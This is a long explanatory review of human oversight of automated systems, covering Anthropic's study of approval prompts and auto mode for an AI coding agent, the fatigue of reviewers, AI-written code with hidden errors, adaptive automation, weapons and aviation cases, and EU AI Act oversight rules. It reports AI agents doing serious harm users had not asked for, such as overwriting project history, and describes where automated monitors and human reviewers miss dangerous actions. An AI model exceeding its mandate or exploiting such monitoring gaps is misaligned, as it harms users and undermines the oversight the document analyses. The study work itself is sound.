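The testers also had less reason to be careful than people working on their own code, because a mistake could not destroy anything they cared about. Some may also have assumed that a test environment was safe. The 13.6% is therefore a doubtful estimate of how often people would stop a dangerous command in their own projects. Anthropic also published the study to justify its plan to make auto mode the default for most individual subscribers and small teams.

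The experiment measured only how many dangerous commands each side stopped, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. In Anthropic's earlier tests, auto mode blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, auto mode detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had approved. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" some work has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

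Auto mode also has the base-rate problem. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, auto mode would block about 8 of the 10 dangerous commands in a set of 10,000, along with about 40 harmless ones. That is about five false alarms for each correct block. But the agent handles most of these false alarms by trying another approach, so nobody has to read them. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

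Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. In 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, an AI model judged that the agent had done serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for. The result complements the experiment because these users had real projects at stake. However, they chose their own settings, and people who approve commands by hand may do so because their work is riskier. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems their business runs on.

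### Programmers who checked and still missed the fault

With fewer requests, people would have more time for each, but they also need to know what to look for. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills use an AI agent to write six short programs each. Two of the six were correct, two contained an error that made an automatic test fail, and two contained an error that the test did not detect. The researchers told participants beforehand that the test covered only basic functions. Participants could inspect the code, run it with their own examples, question the agent and correct mistakes before moving on.

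Participants fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 cases (39%). After 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

| Stage reached | Cases |
|---|---|
| Program with a hidden error | 71 |
| Participant did some checking beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
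| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two errors without a check aimed at a particular risk.

Nearly all participants did some checking. They most often missed errors because their checks were too general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own work. In one task, the program was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds, so it gave correct totals whenever participants entered only ordinary charges. Entering a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the total should have been zero.

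Alert fatigue doesn't explain these failures well, since participants had only six programs to review. Some treated the passed test as proof that the code was correct, which is closer to automation bias. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden errors, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who seldom did.

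After the first three programs, participants saw which of their solutions had failed. Their success rate with hidden errors then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to check in the second round, but they recognised more of the errors. Their confidence barely changed.

A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came right after a program that had failed its test, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came between the failure and the hidden error. This evidence is weak because those 11 cases come from six people and the tasks varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. The pattern resembles the simulator experiments, in which recent failures kept people checking.

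Two-thirds of the programs in the study were flawed. Someone whose agent makes a hidden error in one program out of 100 has less reason to be suspicious and would probably miss a larger share of the errors. Professional programmers who know their project well might do better, though the code they review is longer.

### When asking more often catches less

If each approval request makes people less likely to read the next one carefully, they could catch fewer dangerous actions when software asks about everything than when it asks selectively. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this trade-off for AI agents. In the model, software gives every action a risk score, allows those below a threshold and sends the rest to a person. A lower threshold sends the person more of the dangerous actions, but also more of the harmless ones.

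In the model, the reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of requests reaches a capacity C. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each request, until it reaches 20%. For request number ℓ, the chance is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a day, ten of them dangerous, and the reviewer has a capacity of 25. One version of the software requests approval for the 30 riskiest actions, which include eight of the dangerous ones. The reviewer is still fresh, has an average reliability of 99%, and catches an average of 7.9 of those eight. Another version requests approval for 200 actions, including all ten dangerous ones. If the dangerous actions are spread evenly through the day, the reviewer's average reliability falls to 38%, which means catching an average of 3.8 of the ten.

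Asking less often is safer only if the software can tell which actions are harmless, so that the requests it leaves out are mostly pointless. If it chose which actions to ask about at random, 30 requests would include only 0.3 dangerous actions on average, and 200 would include two. The tired reviewer would then catch more by looking at 200, because even a 20% chance of catching a dangerous action is better than never seeing it.

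Turan applied the model to 125 agent actions, using risk scores from fixed rules and an AI model. The table shows what share of actions the software should send to the reviewer so that the fewest dangerous ones get through.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
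| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These percentages would be poor targets for companies. Turan chose mostly difficult cases and labelled two-thirds of them as dangerous or in need of approval, so even the best setting sends most of them to the reviewer. In ordinary use, where dangerous actions are rare, the best share to send would probably be much smaller. People also disagree about what counts as dangerous. Turan had an AI model label the actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The most cautious labelled 45 as safe, and the most relaxed labelled 87.

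This simulation involved no real reviewers, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire with each request. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect and never recovers from fatigue, whereas real reviewers make mistakes from the start and can take breaks. Anthropic's testers, for example, stopped only 17% of dangerous commands early in a session.

If reviewers' attention fades because of time spent on the task, as in vigilance experiments, cutting the number of requests may do little to keep them alert. Anthropic's figures don't show whether time or the number of requests is responsible, because testers who had seen more requests had generally also worked longer. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving people sessions of equal length with different numbers of requests and planting the same dangerous command near the end.

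## Dividing the task differently: function allocation and adaptive automation

Even a supervisor who gets few requests and knows what to look for has the job of checking a machine that is nearly always right. Designers can change that job by leaving more of the work to the person or by moving work between the two as conditions change. Function allocation is the decision about which parts of a task the machine does and which the person does.

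### Fitts's list

In a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control, the psychologist Paul Fitts and nine colleagues listed six things that people did better than the machines of the time and five that the machines did better.

| People | Machines |
|---|---|
| Detect faint sights and sounds | Respond quickly and apply force smoothly and precisely |
| Recognise patterns of light or sound | Do repetitive, routine work |
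| Improvise and adapt procedures | Store information briefly, then erase it completely |
| Store a lot of information for a long time and recall what is relevant | Reason deductively, including calculation |
| Reason inductively | Do many different things at once |
| Exercise judgement | |

A designer who follows the Fitts list gives each function to the human or the machine, whichever does it better. De Winter and Dodou (2011) argue in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* that the list has survived decades of criticism partly because it is plausible and easy to interpret. Researchers still test the idea. In *Fitts' List Revisited*, Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025) studied how a person and a robot should divide control of position and force in a shared physical task.

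The list goes out of date quickly. Software now recognises growths in a colonoscopy image, and computers store far more than anyone can remember. Updating the list would require extensive data on how well people perform under each new system's conditions. An engineer named Price wrote in 1985 that such data did not exist and probably never would. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning say they think events have proved him right.

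The list also treats functions as separable, but a driver who gives up steering loses some of the information it provided about the road. A fixed division gives the person the same share of the work on a quiet night as in an emergency.

Following Fitts's list can even create the job of supervising the machine, because the machine gets the routine work and the person waits for a case that needs judgement. Fitts's group suggested instead that "machines should monitor men", whereas Uber asked Vasquez to monitor the machine.

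### Four stages, each automated to some level

Few tasks are entirely manual or automatic. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different level. At the decision stage, a machine at a low level of automation offers several options. At a higher level, it picks one and carries it out unless a person objects, and at the highest it acts without consulting anyone.

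The sepsis warning software that Epic sells to hospitals mainly automates the second stage.

| Stage | What the software does | What staff do | Level of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Reads the patient's record | Examine the patient, take samples and enter results | Partial |
| Analysing it | Calculates the risk of sepsis and flags high scores | Judge whether the alert is right | High |
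| Deciding | Nothing | Choose tests and treatment | None |
| Acting | Nothing | Give the antibiotics | None |

Suppose a hospital let the software order antibiotics unless a doctor cancelled the order within ten minutes. The software would be no better at detecting sepsis, but the treatment decision would now be highly automated. The doctor's job would change from choosing a treatment to catching a wrong one.

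### What more automation costs when it fails

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it had a higher level of automation within a stage or if it also automated later stages. For each experiment, they calculated how consistently each measure, such as performance or workload, rose or fell with more automation, using a statistic called Kendall's τ. If there are no ties,

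τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

An experiment with three degrees of automation has three pairs to compare. If performance was higher with the more automated system in two pairs and lower in one, τ is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. A τ of 1 means that the measure rose with every increase in automation, and a τ of −1 means that it fell with every increase. A negative τ is undesirable when the measure is performance but desirable when it is workload.

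| Measure | Experiments | Average τ | p-value (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |

More automation improved performance while the system worked, but worsened it when the system failed and people had to do the task by hand. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

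The evidence for the benefit is much stronger than the evidence for the harm. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. The more usual two-tailed tests would double the p-values, leaving only the benefit during normal operation significant at the 5% level. The averages also don't measure the size of the effects, because the researchers ranked conditions by whether they differed significantly, so a slight harm counts the same as a disastrous one.

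The harm seemed greatest when automation moved from analysing information to making decisions. Six experiments compared these two kinds of system, and their average τ was 0.68 for normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown. Someone who still has to choose what to do must keep track of the situation, which could explain the difference. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and members of the meta-analysis team had run both. The −0.90 is therefore a weak basis for a general design rule, though it is a good reason to do more experiments.

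Even a well-established trade-off would not settle how much to automate. Imagine that a more automated system saves $5 on every job that goes normally, but that the operator's poorer response costs an extra $2,000 whenever it fails. With a failure probability of p, the extra automation is worthwhile if

5(1 − p) > 2,000p

which holds when p is below about 1 in 400. At one failure in 1,000 jobs, the company gains about $3 per job, and at one in 100 it loses about $15. The extra $2,000 may itself rise as failures become rarer, because the operator gets less practice.

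### The challenge from nuclear control rooms

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that the results would hold for professionals doing complex work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they reported an experiment in which eight licensed crews ran a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews worked through operating procedures by hand and with three degrees of computer assistance. In every scenario a pressure relief valve stuck open, and the crew had to close another valve to compensate.

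With more automation, crews did not handle the stuck valve detectably worse, and their workload did not detectably change. Their situation awareness improved, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, raised five objections:

- The valve failed, but the computer assistance did not, so the experiment did not test what happens when automation fails.
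- The measure of situation awareness asked operators which readings were important, not what those readings were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
- Operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight.
- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference.
- The experiment had no measure of performance in normal operation to compare with performance after the failure.

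The first objection is weaker than it seems, because the stuck valve also prevented the automated procedure from continuing, which left the crew to deal with the problem. The second is more damaging, since an operator who takes over needs to know the current state of the plant. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning held to their conclusion after adding data from two more scenarios and again finding no effect on response time or task performance. The new data make a large effect in this setting less likely, but more data of the same kind can't answer the objections about what the experiment measured.

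Their earlier presentation, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), describes three other nuclear studies. In a French simulator, automated procedures made normal operation more efficient and had no detectable effect on workload, situation awareness or the handling of failures, but most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, and they worked alone. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power. Researchers identified 17 cases in which operators had probably been out of the loop. After experts examined these cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected harm to performance was absent.

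The third study raises a more basic problem. The researchers tried to use records of what the plant's controllers and safety systems had done to calculate how automated each of six realistic scenarios was, but they could justify almost any ranking of the scenarios depending on the formula. Several airlines had similar trouble. They told their pilots to think in terms of fixed levels of automation, then dropped the idea because pilots can combine the autopilot, autothrottle and flight director in many ways. Just before the Asiana crash, for example, the autopilot was off and the autothrottle was on but not controlling speed, a combination that no single level describes.

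*Impact of Automation* (Balfe et al.), another study of a complex control task, also favours automation. Workload fell as automation increased, during both disruptions and normal operation, and performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. Designers therefore can't assume that a moderate level is always safest. They have to test their own system with its real operators and include automation failures in the test.

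### Moving tasks back and forth

A designer can let the division of tasks change during the work instead of looking for one best division. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D’Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a US Army review, distinguishes three arrangements. Static automation keeps the same division unless the person switches a function on or off. Adaptable automation lets the person adjust how much the machine does. Adaptive automation shifts tasks itself in response to the situation or the person's condition.

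Adaptive automation works as a control loop, like a thermostat. At a waterworks, it might run as follows:

1. **Trigger.** Software estimates that the operator's workload has reached 75 on a scale of 100.
2. **Rule.** The system takes over a task whenever workload stays above 70 for two minutes.
3. **Shift.** It starts scheduling the pumps and tells the operator that it has done so.
4. **Return.** When workload has fallen far enough, it hands the scheduling back.

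*Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the aim of adaptive automation as keeping workload within a suitable range, because having too little to do can be as harmful as having too much. The system can therefore also give work to a person who is underused.

Designers can choose among several kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
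| Event | A Level 3 car reaches roadworks and asks the driver to take over | The driver may be alert or asleep when it happens |
| Workload | The system counts the jobs waiting for an operator | One hard job can take more effort than five easy ones |
| Physiology | Heart rate, brain activity or eye movements suggest overload | A heart also beats faster after coffee or a climb up the stairs |
| Performance | The operator starts to miss faults | The system can count a miss only if it knows about the fault |

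A driver monitoring system could also serve as a trigger, although a camera can't detect whether someone looking at the road is thinking about it. The rule for how much to hand over needs as much thought as the trigger. Lagu's *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems* compared handing over a whole function with handing over part of it, using either performance or heart rate as the trigger.

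### Ten minutes of manual control

In the best-known experiment on adaptive automation as a remedy for complacency, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) gave people more work. Their study, *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, used a flight simulation much like the one in the 1993 complacency experiment. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while supervising automated engine gauges in three 30-minute sessions.

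Everyone in one group took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, then returned them to the automation. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly did so. The comparison groups' gauges stayed automated throughout. Everyone detected few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. After the manual period, both groups that had one detected significantly more.

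The experiment is direct evidence that a short return to manual work can improve later supervision. The researchers changed the task rather than just telling people to pay attention, and the improvement continued after the automation resumed control. It might have come from a fresh sense of how the gauges behave, or just from a change of activity. The experiment ended 40 minutes after the manual period, so it does not show how often a supervisor would need to repeat the manual work over months on the job.

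The result also gives little support to sophisticated triggers, because the first group, which took over at a time the researchers had fixed in advance, improved too. An employer could get the same effect with a timetable, much like Bainbridge's recommendation of some hands-on control in every shift.

A performance trigger would also be hard to use outside the laboratory. The researchers had planned every failure, so they knew which ones each participant missed. A real system can't count failures that neither it nor its supervisor has detected. Its operators could simulate failures to test the supervisor, but they would have to make sure that responses to them caused no real harm.

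### Who should decide?

With adaptable automation, the person decides when to reassign a task, and so knows that it has been reassigned and why. But Vogl and colleagues point out that adjusting the automation is itself a task, which can intrude on pilots who are already overtaxed. A complacent supervisor also has no reason to ask for more manual work. For example, few of the Boeing 747 pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

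Adaptive automation spares the person this decision but can surprise them. In Sarter and Woods's survey, 737 pilots described being surprised by mode changes they had not commanded. These changes usually had a sensible purpose, but they still left pilots wondering what the aircraft was doing.

A compromise is for the system to propose a shift and the person to accept or refuse it. This works best when proposals are rare. If they come every few minutes, people will probably start approving them unread, as programmers do with AI agents' requests. The system also needs a rule for what happens if nobody answers, since an overloaded person is most likely to miss the proposal.

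Vogl and colleagues recommend automation that responds to the pilot's mental state but also lets pilots override it, adjust it to their preferences and take manual control at intervals. These suggestions are sensible but have had little testing. The team's search for aviation research from 2014 to 2023 returned 2,555 records, about half of them duplicates. Screening left 133 papers, most of which were reviews or design proposals, and only 13 had applied adaptive automation. Those 13 used systems too different to compare, so the team used its own judgement to condense 40 recommendations into ten.

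### Every shift is a handoff

Adaptive automation is supposed to prevent failed handoffs, but it does so by adding more of them. Suppose that a system fails once in 100 working days, and that a daily period of manual control raises the supervisor's chance of catching the failure from 40% to 70%. The manual periods then prevent

0.01 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.003 accidents per day

Each manual period requires two handoffs, one to the person and one back to the machine. If a botched handoff does as much harm as a missed failure, the manual periods are worthwhile only if less than 0.15% of handoffs go wrong, or about one in 670. That may be easy at a waterworks, where the operator can take several minutes over the handoff, but it would be much harder in a car at 130 km/h.

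Inaccurate triggers make the balance worse. Suppose a monitor checks an operator once a minute during an eight-hour shift that includes ten minutes of overload. If it detects 90% of the overloaded minutes and wrongly flags 5% of the others, it will produce about nine correct flags and 24 false ones. The system could wait for several flagged minutes in a row before acting, but its help would then arrive later. Physiological signals also differ from person to person, so Vogl and colleagues advise tailoring such systems to each pilot.

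An adaptive system can correctly detect that a supervisor is missing failures and still respond wrongly, because the supervisor may be bored and need more to do, or may already have too much to do. In the 1996 experiment, the people who monitored poorly were already steering and managing fuel when the researchers gave them a further task. The extra task helped in that simulation, but during a real emergency the same rule could add work for someone who was already failing to cope.

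Tasks can also bounce back and forth. Suppose that the waterworks system takes over pump scheduling when workload rises above 70 and returns it when workload drops below 70, and that the scheduling itself adds 20 points. An operator at 75 loses the task and drops to 55. The system therefore returns it, workload climbs back to 75, and the cycle starts again. To prevent this, the designer needs a lower threshold for returning the task than for taking it. If the system takes a task above U and the task adds w points, it should return the task only when workload is below

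U − w = 70 − 20 = 50

A threshold of 45 leaves some margin for errors in the estimate. But a wider gap keeps the operator off the task for longer, so they may know less about the pumps when they get it back.

Frequent shifts also make it easier to lose track of who is doing what. If the operator thinks the machine is scheduling the pumps and the machine has just returned the job, nobody is doing it. The Asiana pilots made this mistake about what was controlling their speed after a single mode change. An adaptive system should announce each shift, show its current tasks in one place, and keep doing a task until the person confirms taking it over.

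### Steering together

A driver and car can also avoid some handoffs by steering at the same time. Researchers call this shared control, as opposed to traded control, in which only one of them steers at a time. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) presents a debate about the merits of shared control.

Some Level 2 cars already let the driver and the system share the steering to a modest degree. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist stay on when the driver makes a small steering correction within the lane. Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise stop steering when the driver does this. A Tesla driver then has to switch the system back on, while Super Cruise can resume by itself once the driver has returned to the centre of the lane and stopped steering.

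IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes an online survey of 1,260 owners of cars with partial automation. The owners watched videos filmed from the driver's position with the automation on, then said what they would do. In one video, the road was clear. In the others, the car passed a pickup truck whose trailer was touching the lane line, and in the more alarming version the truck had also been weaving.

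| Situation | Would steer to one side of the lane | Would keep hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 36% more likely | Similar |
| Truck on the lane line | 26% more likely | 40% less likely |
| Truck that had been weaving | 29% more likely | 48% less likely |

The figures compare owners whose cars allow shared steering with owners whose cars don't. They are relative differences, so "40% less likely" could mean a drop from 50% of owners to 30%, or from 5% to 3%.

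Most owners in both groups believed that their car allowed shared steering, so their beliefs about the system can't fully explain the difference. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that drivers are less willing to intervene if they have to keep switching the system back on. Different kinds of people may also buy different makes of car. The two groups' similar answers about keeping their hands on the wheel on a clear road are weak evidence against that explanation, although their different answers about steering on the same road support it.

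The survey measured what people said they would do after a video had drawn their attention to a truck, not whether they would notice the truck on an ordinary drive. The Fords in the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes were both using BlueCruise, which allows shared steering, but neither driver steered away from the stopped car ahead.

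## Designs and laws that rely on human oversight

Shared steering gives a driver something to do, but it doesn't ensure the driver notices a stopped car. Companies and lawmakers still rely on people to catch machines' errors, so they need to know how much protection a human supervisor adds.

### How much harm a supervisor prevents

Harm occurs when the machine fails and the supervisor doesn't catch the failure in time:

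harm rate = failure rate × (1 − rescue probability)

Suppose engineers make a machine ten times as reliable, and its supervisor, who now sees very few failures, catches a much smaller share of them.

| Failure rate | Share rescued | Harm per million cases with a supervisor | Harm per million cases without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30% | 70 | 100 |

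Failures fall by 90%, but harm falls by only 30%. If the supervisor had originally rescued 95% of failures, harm would have risen from 50 cases per million to 70.

The supervisor of the better machine still prevents 30 harms per million cases, so removing the supervisor would make the system more dangerous. But if supervisors also cause harm by overriding the machine when it is right, and do so more than 30 times per million cases, or about once in 33,000, the machine is safer alone.

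A company may also release a less reliable machine because it expects the supervisor to catch the failures. If the rescue probability is r, the supervisor's benefit disappears once the failure rate has grown by a factor of

1/(1 − r)

If r is 30%, that factor is about 1.43, so a company that tolerates 43% more failures because someone is watching cancels the supervisor's entire benefit.

### Can people do this job at all?

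The pessimistic view is that people become worse supervisors as machines improve. A person who sees almost no failures loses practice and has less reason to check, and a computer can act faster than anyone can follow. Training doesn't change any of this. On this view, Bainbridge was right to call the monitor's task impossible, and companies should either automate the response to a failure or not build the system.

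The optimistic case for human oversight starts with successful rescues. Of the 29 airliner crews in the BEA's records who lost their speed readings, 28 kept flying safely. In the simulator experiments, people whose only task was to watch the gauges caught nearly every failure. Supervision may therefore work when people have enough time, can see the failure, practise often, have the authority to stop the machine, and don't have too many cases to examine.

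The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, takes a similar list from Sterz and colleagues in its 2025 guidance, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. It adds that the overseer must want to do the job properly. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt system sent welfare recipients debt notices based on mismatched income records. Staff could have corrected the notices, but managers rewarded them for volume, and many processed the notices without a proper review.

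Attaching an explanation to each decision is also not enough to make a failure visible. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with advice from software. Their choices became less accurate when the advice was wrong and came with a simple, readable explanation.

### Patriot and AEGIS

The US Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS are air-defence systems that track aircraft and missiles by radar and can shoot them down. In their automatic modes, both can fire on their own unless a person halts the engagement. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the two services used these similar systems.

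| | Army, Patriot | Navy, AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Several qualified sailors help identify a target, even when the system could do it alone |
| Training | Critics said it relied on rote drills | A 1991 manual warned that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might be faulty |
| Accident | In 2003, two misidentifications of coalition aircraft led to three deaths | In 1988, the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people |
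| The crew's mistake | Trusting a wrong identification | Misreading correct information |

The Army chose its default because a crew has very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. According to Kahn and colleagues, Patriot crews had become biased towards "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Those habits suit missile defence but are dangerous around friendly aircraft. In some of the 2003 incidents the system was in a semi-automatic mode, and the person with the final decision confirmed the mistaken engagement.

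The *Vincennes* crew made the opposite mistake. AEGIS correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending towards them. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time and had received warnings of an attack. In the harm formula, this is the case where the person causes harm that the machine alone might have avoided.

Both accidents count against the simple belief that a human decision makes a weapon safe. They fit the conditional view better, because the crews had authority but little time, and the Patriot crews had little practice in questioning the machine. Still, two accidents are a poor test, because nobody has compared how often crews of each system correctly stopped an engagement, and the two services faced different threats. The Navy's warning about faulty equipment also came three years after the *Vincennes* accident, and the same manual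 told sailors to assume an unidentified contact was hostile if time was short.

### Stopping first and asking later

Engineers can design a machine to reach a safe state before it requests human help, so that nobody has to intervene at the last second. A Level 4 car does this with its minimal risk manoeuvre, and an automated check does something similar when it blocks an AI agent's command without waiting for a person.

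A driverless taxi that meets a blocked road could stop and ask a remote worker whether to go around the obstacle. The worker advises, while the car remains responsible for steering and braking. Because the car has stopped, it can wait for the answer. Drivers often need about 27 seconds to recover from another task before taking control, according to a review cited in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025), and a car at 130 km/h covers nearly a kilometre in that time.

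People who monitor ships from shore find it harder to form an accurate picture of the situation, according to research included in a small review by Saghafian and colleagues. Experienced operators were better at avoiding unnecessary interventions and at handling emergencies with several alarms. These findings concern ships under way, so they may understate how well remote staff can advise a vehicle that has already stopped.

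Requests can also arrive all at once. Suppose 100 taxis each ask for help every two hours and each request takes two minutes. That makes 100 minutes of work per hour, which two people can just manage. If a power cut turns off the traffic lights and each taxi asks every ten minutes, the work grows to 1,200 minutes per hour. The company then needs at least 20 people, and taxis waiting for help block the streets until it finds them.

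Some systems, such as an airliner in flight, have no safe state to stop in.

### Planted failures, second reviewers and rotation

Where people must keep watching, an employer can plant simulated failures among the real cases. Airport baggage screening uses Threat Image Projection, software that inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments. Screeners learn immediately whether they caught each one.

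Planted failures can keep people alert by making targets less rare. This is plausible because people in the simulator experiments who had recently seen more failures later caught more of them. The EDPS recommends the method but gives no figures for how much it improves detection.

The better-supported benefit of planting errors is that it measures how often supervisors catch them. An employer who plants 100 errors and finds that a supervisor catches 40 can estimate the probability of a catch at roughly 30% to 50%. Without planted errors, an employer whose machine fails once in 10,000 cases would have to wait for about a million cases to collect 100 real failures, and might never learn of the ones everybody missed.

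The estimate applies only to failures that resemble the planted ones. Supervisors may also stop taking the errors they find seriously. If one case in 100 contains a planted error and one in 10,000 a real one, about 99% of the errors they find will be tests.

Employers can also add a second reviewer. If each reviewer independently catches 30% of failures, together they catch

1 − 0.7² = 51%

An error that one reviewer misses is often harder than average for the next to catch. Anthropic's testers stopped about 14% of all the dangerous commands but only 5% of those that the automated check had missed. The EDPS notes that reviewers who work in parallel, without seeing each other's answers, avoid being swayed by the first judgement. Reviewing in sequence allows more reflection, but the second reviewer may defer to the first.

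Rotating supervisors addresses fatigue. Mackworth's participants recovered completely after half an hour away from the clock, which is good evidence for short watches, at least on simple tasks. However, every shift change is a handoff, and the new supervisor needs time to learn the system's current state. The EDPS also recommends rotating auditors and review panels over longer periods, so that they don't become too close to the organisations they examine.

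### Reviewing samples: prescriptions in Utah

When there are too many decisions for anyone to review, people can examine a sample. Utah began a pilot in October 2026 that lets an AI system from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions. As Bruce (2026) describes in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, physician review loosens in three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription.
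2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the damage a mistake can do. Utah's contract with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), runs for 12 months and specifies that it is not an endorsement.

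A clean record in the early stages would be limited evidence of safety. If physicians found no errors in 500 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, assuming they noticed every error. If they noticed only a third, it could be as high as about 1.8%.

Sampling also works differently from a rescue. It does nothing for a patient whose prescription nobody checks, but it can reveal a fault that the company then corrects, which lowers the failure rate for later patients. Suppose the AI treats 400 patients a week, a physician checks 20 at random, and 1% of prescriptions are wrong. The chance that the week's sample contains an error is

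1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

Suppose an AI system issues 400 prescriptions a week, 1% of them are wrong, and a reviewer checks a random sample of 20 each week. The reviewer would take five or six weeks on average to find the first error, and by then about 22 patients would have received a wrong prescription. If 10% were wrong, the first week's sample would contain an error 88% of the time. Small samples therefore reveal common faults much more reliably than rare ones, so they suit decisions where a single mistake is mild and reversible.

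The European Data Protection Supervisor warns that reviewing only a sample of decisions can miss errors that mainly affect one group of people. It recommends representative samples and more frequent checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. The Utah pilot is too new to provide evidence of how well its stages work.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European Union law requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include safety components of regulated products and systems used in sensitive areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system safely.

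Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act seems to be the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They doubt that the provision will achieve much. The duty to enable awareness falls on the developer, although workload, motivation and the employer's organisation also contribute to the bias. The organisation that uses the system has a separate duty to appoint competent overseers. A regulator would also struggle to prove that bias had affected a decision when nobody can establish what the right decision was.

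Awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions do not prevent it. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards supporting the law should refer to current research on the bias.

Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, although a false match in those areas can lead to an arrest.

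None of these duties apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in the listed sensitive areas, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared by then.

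### Do oversight rules legitimise bad systems?

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, argued in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) that laws of this kind can do harm. He examined 41 policy documents, including laws, proposed laws and official guidance, and concluded that people can't reliably perform the oversight these policies require. He argued that the policies therefore create a false sense of security, which lets governments adopt faulty algorithms and shift the blame for errors onto junior staff.

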